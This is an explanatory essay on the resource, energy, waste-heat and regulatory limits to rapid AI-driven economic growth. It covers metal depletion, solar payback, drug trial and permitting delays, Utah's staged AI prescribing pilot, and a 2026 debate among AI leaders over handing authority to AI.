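An economy that built factories and power plants much faster would also use metal and fuel much faster. Whether it would run short depends on how much of each material exists, what it costs to extract, and how quickly mines and wells can produce it. Geologists use "resources" for all the material that people might one day extract, and "reserves" for the part that companies could extract profitably now. Reserves grow when prices rise or extraction methods improve.

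Lithium shows how quickly compound growth could use up a large resource. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses US Geological Survey figures of about 115 million tonnes for the world's lithium resources and 240,000 tonnes for yearly extraction. At that rate, the lithium would last about 480 years. If extraction doubled every year, it would last a little over eight years, but by then the world would be extracting more than 300 times as much lithium each year as it does now.

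### Why copper becomes more expensive to mine

Miners usually dig the richest ore first. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now, so a tonne of metal that once took 50 tonnes of ore now takes about 200. The mine has to dig, haul and grind all of that rock, but smelting costs hardly change because the mill first turns any ore into a concentrate of about 30% copper. Binder therefore assumes that the equipment a mine needs for each tonne of copper is inversely proportional to the percentage of copper in the ore.

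Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take roughly as much again, and each further expansion would require mining poorer ore.

| Size of economy | Ore grade | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining equipment per tonne, relative to now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1.0 |
| 2 times larger | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 |
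| 5 times larger | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 |
| 10 times larger | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 |

The rule is only approximate. Binder cites a study of 34 metals in which the energy used by the whole supply chain rose more slowly than the rule predicts, in proportion to 1/(ore grade)^0.6. That would lower the last figure from 3.3 to about 2.1. Another study found that the energy needed for mining and milling rises faster than the rule predicts, because poorer ore needs finer grinding.

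The bottom row is also the least reliable. Ten times today's stock would be 8 billion tonnes of copper, so miners would have to extract another 7.2 billion. Estimates of all the copper left to mine, including undiscovered deposits, are between 5 and 6 billion. Ordinary mills also stop being practical when ore contains only about 0.2% copper. Near 0.1%, they would reach what the geologist Brian Skinner called the mineralogical barrier. Below it, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains that a mill can sort from the rest of the rock. Single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common rock instead, and a plant would have to break down the rock chemically, using perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that his smooth curve probably fails at this point.

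An economy ten times as large would have to use copper more sparingly, mainly by replacing it with aluminium. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large with aluminium windings as with copper, which matters in a phone or a car but not in most factories.

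Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, so the main cost of producing it is electricity, at roughly 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. Replacing all 23 million tonnes of copper now mined each year would take half that weight of aluminium. Smelting it would use about 170 terawatt-hours, or 0.6% of the world's annual electricity use.

### How fast mines could expand

Doubling the copper in use within one year would take about 35 times the present annual output of the world's mines. Doubling it over ten years would take about 3.5 times that output each year. An automated economy that started small could avoid the worst shortages, because its first few doublings would need little metal compared with world output.

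Binder's calculation accounts for the cost of poorer ore better than for the time it takes to open a mine. His main estimate assumes an average lag of six months for all structures, including those at mines. Large mines would raise the same planning problem as chip plants. If a mine took five years to open, an economy growing at a rate of 0.59 a year would be 19 times as large by the time the mine produced anything, although planners could extend existing mines in the meantime.

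### Iron, lithium and the scarcer metals

Iron is much less of a problem than copper. Its ores contain between 30% and 65% iron, so even the poorest ore requires only about twice as much digging per tonne of iron as the best. The table gives Binder's estimates of how much more mining equipment each tonne of metal would need as the economy grew.

| Metal | 2 times larger | 5 times larger | 10 times larger | A way around the shortage |
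|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Not needed at this scale |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Not needed at this scale |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | Aluminium |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Deposits on the sea floor |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Motors without rare earths |
| Iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Equipment that needs no iridium |

Dysprosium helps motor magnets work at high temperatures. It occurs mixed with other rare earth metals in fixed proportions, so a company that wanted more of it would have to process 50 to 100 times its mass in metals that few people would buy. One common design of electrolyser, a device that splits water to produce hydrogen, uses iridium. The world produces only 7 or 8 tonnes of iridium a year, enough for about 20 gigawatts of that design, but an older design uses none.

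Scarcer metal would slow growth only slightly if companies could always get more by spending more. Even if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took 20 times as much equipment as now, the growth rate in Binder's model would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75, because mining accounts for about 4% of the supply chain for new equipment. But the model doesn't include a point at which the metal runs out, so its results don't rule out an absolute shortage.

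Some of the remaining limits come from human decisions. One region of the Pacific sea floor holds an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel in loose lumps called nodules, about twice the reserves on land. As of 2025, nobody had mined the nodules commercially. Binder attributes this to the International Seabed Authority's unfinished rules rather than to a lack of technology.

### Oil, gas and coal

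Unlike copper, oil is mostly gone once people use it. Binder estimates that about a third of all the oil extracted so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into building the equipment that exists today. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. An economy four times as large would need to add three times today's equipment, which would take all 1,500 billion barrels and leave nothing for cars, ships or heating. Once he allows for such uses during construction, oil could support little more than a doubling of the economy.

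This estimate depends on the economy using oil as it does now. Oil mainly powers transport, which can run on electricity, and chemical plants can make liquid fuel from coal or gas. Natural gas would last until the economy was about eight to ten times its present size. Burning coal would cause disastrous climate change long before the coal ran out. Fast growth would therefore soon depend on electricity from sources other than fossil fuels.

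Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, so Binder assumes that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel. Solar farms and nuclear plants still need more equipment for the energy they supply, so the economy reproduces itself more slowly. The table gives his growth rates if all output is reinvested and there are no construction lags, using projected 2030 costs for solar and nuclear power.

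| Energy source | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the equipment | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |

Binder's main growth rate of 0.59 is probably too high for a fully electric economy. Before construction lags, the rate is 0.70, which is meant to allow for both poorer ores and the switch from fossil fuels, but his own figure for solar with batteries is only 0.45. Lags of the same average length would lower that to about 0.40, and the economy would double every 1.7 years instead of every 1.2. Four hours of storage also wouldn't last through a winter night, so a reliable solar grid would need more batteries, long-distance lines or backup from another source. Even at 0.40, though, the economy would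 be more than 50 times larger after a decade.

### How cheap solar power could become

A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 megajoules a day would repay its energy in ten days. Even if everything else were free and factories used all of that energy to make new panels, the number of panels could grow by only a tenth each day. If T is the payback time, the growth rate therefore has an upper bound:

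g ≤ 1/T

The same bound applies to every industry, measured in its own product. Steel mills, for example, have to produce the steel in their own equipment and in everything used to make that equipment. For an economy running on present-day solar farms, Binder puts the payback time at about a month for machine tools and 1.57 years for electricity. Growth therefore can't exceed 1/1.57, or 0.64 a year. The requirements of other industries lower this limit to 0.48 a year.

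Binder asks how much faster a power system could produce the energy used to build it if engineers designed it for that purpose. Present-day solar panels last about 25 years, and much of their weight makes them durable. He replaces them with a thin plastic film that rolls out over the ground and lasts a year. It would contain two layers of perovskite, a cheap crystalline material that absorbs light. A square metre would take about 4.1 megajoules to make and deliver 40 watts on average, so the film alone would produce the energy used to make it in a little over a day. Adding iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line raises that time to about ten days. The batteries release energy as their iron rusts and store it by turning the rust back into iron.

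Building the factories takes energy too. When Binder includes the factories, along with the time needed to process materials and build the plants, the system's shortest possible doubling time is 16 days. With factories like today's, the system would take about a month to double.

Many details are uncertain. Nobody makes perovskite film like this at scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, not a full year. But even if the payback time were ten times longer than Binder estimates, it would still be shorter than that of current solar farms. His analysis makes it unlikely that the energy needed to build power systems would keep the doubling time above a year. It doesn't show that the whole economy could double in weeks, since robots and chips have longer supply chains. In his model, making energy free raises the growth rate of a fossil-fuel economy from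 1.15 to only about 1.5, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

Recycling the film would also be essential. Enough film to supply all the energy the world uses today would contain about 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, and known reserves are 6.3 million tonnes. Replacing the film every year without recycling it would use up those reserves in about four years. Companies could extract iodine from seawater, but at a higher cost.

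### How much electricity AI uses now

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world total, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the IEA kept its 2030 forecast close to the previous year's, partly because of queues for turbines and grid connections. The agency expects the world's total electricity use to rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh by 2030, as reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres would therefore account for only about 9% of the increase.

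The International Energy Agency's long-range forecasts show ordinary growth rather than an industrial explosion. In one forecast, covered in Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, world electricity use nearly doubles by 2050, growing less than 3% a year.

AI has become much more energy-efficient, but its total electricity use has not fallen. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But people have started using AI for video and long autonomous tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

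Even a very large digital workforce might need only a small share of the world's electricity. On Binder's central estimates, a server draws about 12 kilowatts and replaces 130 workers, so a billion digital workers would use about 810 TWh a year, less than 3% of the world's present electricity use. If each needed a hundred times as much computing, they would use almost three times as much electricity as the whole world does now. A billion robots drawing one kilowatt each would use about 8,800 TWh a year, nearly a third of the present total.

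### How much sunlight is available

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that limit in about 12 years. If energy use grew 3.1% a year, it would take about 260 years.

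The practical ceiling is probably much lower. The world uses about 20 terawatts (TW), so 3,000 times as much would be 60,000 TW, or a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Binder calculates that covering all land with his solar film would supply about 6,000 TW, which is 300 times present use. Yearly doubling would reach that level in a little over eight years, but covering all land would leave no room for farms, forests or cities. Covering a tenth of the land would supply 30 times present use.

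Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation includes the objection that producing 30 times as much GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. This is right about oil and probably about copper, but there would be enough iron and sunlight. People might still refuse to cover a tenth of the land with solar panels.

### The waste-heat limit

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The amount it radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. If P is the sunlight that Earth absorbs and H is the extra heat that people release, the temperature rises from T₀ to:

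T = T₀ × (1 + H/P)^(1/4)

Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight. Six doublings from 20 TW would bring energy use to 1,280 TW, about 1% of that. With an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), the formula gives about 0.75°C of warming. Three more doublings would bring the warming to about 6°C. These figures leave out feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in warmer air, which would probably increase the warming.

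The calculation applies to nuclear and fossil energy, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, so they add heat only if they absorb more sunlight than the surface they cover. If desert sand absorbs 65% of the light and a panel absorbs 90%, turning 25% of it into electricity, the panel adds about as much heat as the electricity it produces. Over dark ground that already absorbed 90%, it would add almost none. Solar power beamed down from orbit would add heat, as nuclear power does.

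Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use the same physics to calculate when waste heat would raise the planet's surface to the boiling point of water, which they call the Kelvin limit. Energy use would have to grow about 22,000-fold, or e^10, which would take 10/r years at a growth rate of r per year. At 0.15 a year, roughly the recent rate for data centres, they get 67 years.

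Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate that Earth's surface would reach boiling point in 67 years combines the world's entire energy supply, 633 exajoules a year, with the growth rate of data centres, which use only about 0.3% of it. If data centres alone grew at that rate, reaching boiling point would take about 106 years. Nachtrieb and Smith do separate AI from other uses in a computer simulation, where other demand grows by 2% a year, but the 67-year figure comes from a simpler formula. They also compare a boiling surface with Earth's temperature as seen from space, which is about 33°C colder than the actual surface. Correcting this would shorten their estimate by about five years.

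*The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) objects that 67 years is an upper bound, because Earth would become uninhabitable long before the oceans boiled. That is true if all energy use grows by 15% a year, since waste heat would then reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about 27 years. If only data centres' energy use grew that fast, their waste heat would take about 67 years to reach that level, which matches the original figure only by coincidence.

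No evidence suggests that data centres could keep growing this fast for a lifetime, so the model is more useful as an illustration of compound growth than as a forecast. But an industrial explosion would reach the same limit sooner. If all energy use doubled every 1.7 years and none of it came from sunlight on the ground, it would reach the limit after six doublings, or about ten years. Further growth would have to rely on ground-based solar or move into space, where Davidson and his colleagues estimate that solar power could supply a billion times more energy than on Earth.

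### Which shortages aligned AI could ease

Aligned AI could help most with substitution. It could redesign motors to use aluminium, find battery materials that avoid cobalt, or develop a solar film without caesium, another scarce element in Binder's design. It could also search geological surveys for missed deposits, although crews would still have to drill to confirm them. These methods can turn a resource into a reserve or make a scarce metal unnecessary, but they cannot increase the total amount of copper in the ground.

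Efficiency would help less in heavy industry than in computing. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy that physics allows. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that final users consume. A superintelligence would probably find more savings. But if energy use doubled every two years, growth would cancel a 3% saving within about a month.

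Recycling would contribute little while the economy was growing fast. If machines lasted ten years and production doubled every two years, this year's scrap would come from machines built when production was 1/32 of its present level. Recycling every gram would supply about 3% of the metal that factories needed. Once growth stopped, recycling could supply nearly all of it.

Broad material comfort would need far less than these ceilings allow. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use also grew tenfold, to 200 TW, his solar film could supply it by covering about 3% of the land. If nuclear plants supplied it all instead, their waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.1°C. Copper would be a tighter limit at that scale, so engineers would have to design much of the new wiring and machinery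 to use aluminium from the start.

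## Which delays in medical trials, permits and approvals could be shortened

A country with enough aluminium and sunlight for an economy ten times as large could still wait years for permission to build a power line. New medicines usually take longer, because companies have to test them on people before doctors can prescribe them. Some of this time is used to gather evidence or let people object to a decision, but much of the rest is spent waiting for someone to read a file, find a patient or start the next trial.

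### Where the years go in developing a drug

Companies test a drug on people in three phases. Phase I checks its safety in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that it works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. In 2025, clinical development took a median of ten years, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives 8.9 years for 2024 and reports that the time needed to recruit patients for a trial rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months.

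The gaps between trials also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Recruitment for cancer trials became faster, but these trials made up a larger share of the total, which cancelled out the gain.

Other ways of counting give different totals. Smith, Hart and colleagues, in *Accelerating Drug Development*, measured a median of about eight years from the first Phase I trial to the first approval in any country, for drugs approved between 2020 and 2024. A presentation published by ITIF (2024), an American think tank, puts the time from first patent filing or first human test to launch at 11 to 16 years.

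The table divides a hypothetical 15-year project into stages. The recruitment figure assumes three trials at about 16 months each. The other entries are round numbers that allow ten years between the first human test and approval.

| Stage | Years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the molecule | 1.0 | 7% |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 3.0 | 20% |
| Recruiting patients for three trials | 4.0 | 27% |
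| Follow-up after the last patient joins | 2.5 | 17% |
| Gaps between trials, and data analysis | 2.5 | 17% |
| Review by the regulator | 1.0 | 7% |
| Uptake by doctors and insurers | 1.0 | 7% |

### How little instant design would save

Suppose that AI speeds up a fraction p of a project by a factor of k. The rest of the project still takes 1 − p of the original time, and the faster part takes p/k. The whole project therefore speeds up by:

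S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup of a project when only part of it gets faster. The speedup is S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k), where p is the share of the original time that part took and k is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose designing the molecule takes one year of a 15-year project, so p is 1/15. If AI could design it instantly, k would be infinite, but the project would still take 14 years and S would be only 1.07. When AI speeds up several stages by different amounts, the p in (1 − p) becomes their combined share, and each stage adds its own p/k to the denominator.

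| What AI speeds up | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Design becomes instant | 14 years | 1.07 |
| Design and laboratory work become 10 times faster | 11.4 years | 1.3 |
| Gaps, analysis and review also become 10 times faster | 8.3 years | 1.8 |
| Recruitment also becomes 4 times faster | 5.3 years | 2.9 |
| Everything except follow-up becomes instant | 2.5 years | 6.0 |

The second row is generous, because long-term safety tests in animals alone usually take six to nine months.

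Some real drugs have already been developed faster than the fourth row's pace. Amgen's lung cancer drug Lumakras went from its first human test to US approval in about 2.8 years, as Smith and colleagues describe. Amgen chose patients whose tumours had one particular mutation and expanded its Phase I trial directly into Phase II when early results looked good. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then approved the drug because tumours had shrunk in about 36% of patients, without waiting to see whether they lived longer. The FDA's review took only 0.4 years, so an instant decision would have sped up the process from first human test to approval by 17%.

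Lumakras is an unusual case. Even the fastest quarter of drugs typically take five to seven years from Phase I to approval, and most of the fastest ones treat rare diseases or narrow groups of patients. Amgen also had to run further trials after approval to confirm the benefit. But the case shows that companies and regulators can remove most of the gaps between trials if they plan to from the start.

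An aligned AI could do this planning for every drug. It could draft the next trial's protocol while the current one was still running, and search medical records for suitable patients who had agreed to such searches. Patients would still have to volunteer, and recruitment is the longest stage in the table.

### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

The formula describes how long one drug takes, but it doesn't limit how many drugs scientists can work on at once. Amodei relies on this when he predicts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He pictures AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots or human staff, and invents new methods.

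Amodei estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or changing living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. If they drove exactly half of progress and the rest did not speed up, biology would advance 5.5 times as fast. He expects the rest to speed up too, because most other work in biology and medicine follows from these tools.

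His evidence is that the same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many discoveries also came later than necessary. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A superintelligence might have made that connection much sooner, but the example relies on hindsight, since nobody counts the promising connections that turned out to be wrong.

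Amodei thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another. If a hundred independent projects each needed five years of experiments, enough AI researchers and laboratories could finish them all in five years. But a chain of ten discoveries, each needing a year of experiments and the result of the one before, would still take ten years. He therefore strongly doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, although he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years.

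His predictions include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He bases the cancer forecast partly on death rates that have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, deaths would fall by 87% in a century and by 95% in about 150 years, so this forecast requires more than the 50 to 100 years of progress he expects.

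### How better drugs could shrink trials

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need many patients to tell whether it helps. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of patients needed in each is roughly:

n = 16/d²

Trials of more effective drugs need fewer patients, so they can finish recruiting sooner. Suppose a trial is designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual level of statistical significance. If the drug's average effect is only 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much patients differ from one another), the trial needs 400 patients per group. A drug with four times the effect needs only 25. If hospitals could recruit 50 patients a month, filling both groups would take one month instead of 16.

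Treatments with large effects are also easier to approve. Amodei notes that COVID-19 vaccines were approved in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. Better cell and animal models, or accurate simulations, could reduce the number of drugs that fail before one works. If each drug took a year and many projects ran at once, his forecast for medicine would be plausible.

Testing every promising drug would also require an enormous number of volunteers. If AI produced a thousand promising drugs for one disease and each needed 1,500 patients, the trials would need 1.5 million people with that disease. A rare disease might not have enough patients worldwide. AI would then have to choose the best few candidates before human testing, and how well it chose would depend on how accurately its simulations predicted the drugs' effects in people.

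### Studies that would stay slow

A small trial can prove that a drug works without showing that it is safe. Showing that a harm is rare takes many observations, whether the harm is a side effect or a death caused by a driverless car. If none of 25 patients suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95% confident only that fewer than 12% of all users would. To rule out a side effect that harms more than one user in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would have to follow 30,000 people and find no cases, however well the drug worked.

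**Slow harms and benefits.** More volunteers can shorten some long studies. Suppose that 1% of untreated people in an age group die each year and a drug cuts that rate by a fifth. Researchers would need to observe about 630 deaths to detect the difference reliably. That would take three and a half years with 20,000 people and about four months with 200,000. But if the drug only began to prevent deaths after ten years of use, even a trial with a million people would take more than ten years.

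This is why ageing is a particularly hard case for Amodei's timetable. He accepts that scientists might double the human lifespan within ten years without yet knowing it. A blood test that measured how fast someone was ageing would give results sooner, but researchers would first have to show that changing the test result also changed how long people lived, which takes years of follow-up. An AI could look for candidate tests in old blood samples from people whose later health is already on record. That would save much of the follow-up time for benefits and harms that existing drugs also cause, but less for a drug that worked in an entirely new way.

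Treatments to extend life can be tested faster in mice, which live for only two or three years, but a treatment that extends a mouse's life may do nothing for a person. Only about one in 250 compounds that enter laboratory and animal testing reaches the market, and 10% to 20% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI software company that works with drug makers. Researchers could not rely on a simulated patient either until they had compared its predictions with results from many real people.

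### Results from AI-designed drugs

The best evidence so far comes from a pill for psoriasis, a disease that causes inflamed patches of skin. Nimbus Therapeutics designed the pill, zasocitinib, with software that combines physics simulations and machine learning. In a Phase III trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for a rival pill (Campbell, 2026, *EADV 2026*). Both pills block the same enzyme, so computer-aided design appears to have produced a much better molecule for a target that scientists already understood.

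About 55 patients in each group would be enough to reliably show a difference of that size, but the two main trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 people, according to Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*. People take psoriasis pills for years, and international guidelines for long-term medicines generally call for safety data from about 1,500 users, including at least 100 who have taken the drug for a year. The FDA should decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

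Insilico Medicine used AI more ambitiously to develop rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule, and says that this took about 18 months. According to IntuitionLabs, patients on the best dose in a Phase II trial could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients, split between several doses, so a larger and longer trial is needed to confirm the result.

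Few other AI-designed drugs have got this far. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared AI-enabled drugs from small companies with other drugs from similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs succeeded in Phase I, a substantially higher rate than for the other drugs, but they did no better in Phase II. Too few had reached Phase III to compare. The sample was small, and Roland found no sign yet that AI had made drug development faster overall.

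One explanation is that AI has become good at designing safe molecules but is less good at choosing what they should do. Most of the drugs in Roland's comparison act on known targets, and even a perfectly designed molecule fails in Phase II if its target has little to do with the disease. A superintelligence that understood disease better could raise Phase II success rates too. If the share of drugs that passed human trials rose from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if each trial took just as long.

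### Environmental review and nuclear licensing

Large construction projects go through a similar sequence of studies, consultation and decisions. US federal agencies must study a project's environmental effects before funding it or granting it a permit. Fewer than 1% of their decisions require the most detailed study, an environmental impact statement, but many big power lines, mines and pipelines need one. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality examined 1,276 statements finished between 2010 and 2018. They took an average of 4.5 years, with a median of 3.5, and a quarter took more than six.

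Suppose that a typical 42-month review includes 24 months of analysis and writing, 12 months of wildlife surveys, and six months for public comment and a final decision. If AI did the analysis and writing ten times faster, the formula gives a speed-up of about 2.1, and the review would take about 20 months. Ecologists would still have to wait for spring to count nesting birds. People living near the project would also need time to read the proposal and reply, although an AI could explain it in plain language.

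The United States has already made several changes without waiting for superintelligence:

- In 2023, Congress set a two-year deadline for environmental impact statements and limited most of them to 150 pages.
- In May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much a review should cover. The case concerned a railway in Utah whose review had already run to more than 3,600 pages.
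- In July 2025, Congress let developers pay 125% of a review's expected cost in return for a one-year deadline.
- In January 2026, the Council on Environmental Quality completed the withdrawal of its government-wide rules for these reviews, leaving each agency to follow its own procedures.

Nuclear plants need a safety licence as well. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for one in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first reactor began commercial operation in July 2023, more than 15 years after the application. An instant licence would have saved at most four of those years, and construction took most of the rest.

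In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to adopt an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The commission has become faster. In March 2026, it gave the reactor developer TerraPower a construction permit for a plant in Wyoming, about 22 months after accepting the application. The commission's staff had finished the safety review in 18 months instead of the planned 27. TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate the plant.

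Supporters of these reforms argue that slow reviews can harm the environment they are supposed to protect, because a coal plant keeps running while its cleaner replacement waits for a permit. Critics reply that a deadline can force a decision before the evidence is ready. Several agencies have also stopped requiring public comment on draft reviews, which saves time but removes a chance to object. AI could make strict deadlines safer by finishing the analysis early, but it could not replace public consultation.

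### Which delays are worth keeping

A delay has a purpose if something that happens during it could change the decision. Patients in a trial might develop a side effect, or residents might point out that the only road to a hospital crosses the building site. Leaving an application unread for three months serves no such purpose.

| Delay | What it buys | What aligned AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Following patients after treatment | Evidence of late harm | Find earlier warning signs and check them against real outcomes |
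| Public comment | A chance to object | Explain the plan and answer questions from the first day |
| Waiting for an official to read a file | Nothing | Check the file for gaps and help the agency's staff review it |
| Gaps between trials | Sometimes time to think, often nothing | Prepare the next trial while the current one is running |
| Lawsuits | Protection against unlawful decisions | Find legal errors before the agency makes its decision |

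In medicine, regulators can sometimes compare how many lives a delay would save with how many it would lose. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a month and a regulator wants six more months of safety data. Waiting would lose 6,000 lives. If there is a 2% chance that the extra data would reveal a side effect that would otherwise kill 500,000 people, waiting would save 10,000 lives on average, which is more than it would lose. At a 1% chance, it would save only 5,000, and approving the drug sooner would be better. An AI that could estimate the risk more accurately would help regulators decide whether to wait, even if it couldn't shorten the study.

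Regulators have sometimes approved medical products too slowly and sometimes too quickly. Amodei complains that people died while regulators delayed COVID-19 vaccines. In the early 1960s, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. The United States had few cases of the harm it caused, while thousands of babies in countries that allowed it were born with severely malformed limbs after their mothers took it. Regulators may lean towards delay because the public can identify the victims of a bad drug much more easily than the people who died waiting for a good one.

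This kind of calculation can't settle questions of consent. A town may refuse a nuclear plant that would be very safe, and patients may refuse to join a trial that would help others. People have a right to make such decisions even when a superintelligence predicts they will regret them. The superintelligence could fairly offer the town cheaper electricity or a different site, then accept the town's answer.

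### Utah's staged approval of AI prescribing

Regulators have options between checking every decision and checking none. In October 2026, Utah began a trial of an AI system from Nolla Health that issues new prescriptions for acne creams. The trial covers adults without severe acne, and the system can choose only from a preapproved list. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

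ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a three-stage trial. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. The trial ends in October 2027.

If doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the state could be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below 3%. After another 500 cases without one, that limit would fall to 0.5%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, where most mistakes cause little harm, but a heart drug would need far more cases. Nolla Health says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. The disagreements could include both dangerous errors and reasonable differences of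 opinion, so the state needs to know what kind they were.

Doctors objected to this approach in an earlier Utah trial, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Of the 14 members of the state's medical board, 11 asked officials to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because doctors were still approving every renewal. The department promised that the system would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next stage, and that the state could change or cancel the trial. The response did not name an error rate that would count as safe. Without a threshold published in advance, critics can't easily tell whether the state is loosening oversight because of good results or because the schedule calls for it.

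*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen, warns that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. This is true, and it is how the system saves doctors' time. Random checks can measure common errors well, but a weekly sample of 50 prescriptions would probably miss a mistake that affected one patient in 5,000. The state could reduce this risk by checking unusual cases more often and making it easy for patients to report problems.

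Utah can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla trial raises questions under federal law, including whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA permission. The staged design is still a promising model for more capable AI, because it lets people reduce oversight as evidence accumulates and restore it if results get worse.

### Whether people should hand over decisions

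Utah's elected legislators gave state officials the power to waive rules, and the officials used it to let AI do part of a doctor's job. In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should give AI much more authority. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They think refusing would become irrational or even unethical once AI was demonstrably better at preventing disasters and curing disease.

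Mills also quoted Amodei as saying that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But Amodei has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Mills cited as further evidence Amodei's 2024 essay, which imagines AI systems distributing resources to people. The passage is weak evidence that Amodei wants this to happen, because he mentions it as one of several possibilities, alongside a universal basic income, and warns that all of them could have many problems.

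Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said people should have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said gains in speed or safety would never justify giving up democratic legitimacy or people's right to govern themselves. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control" without changing what they build. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

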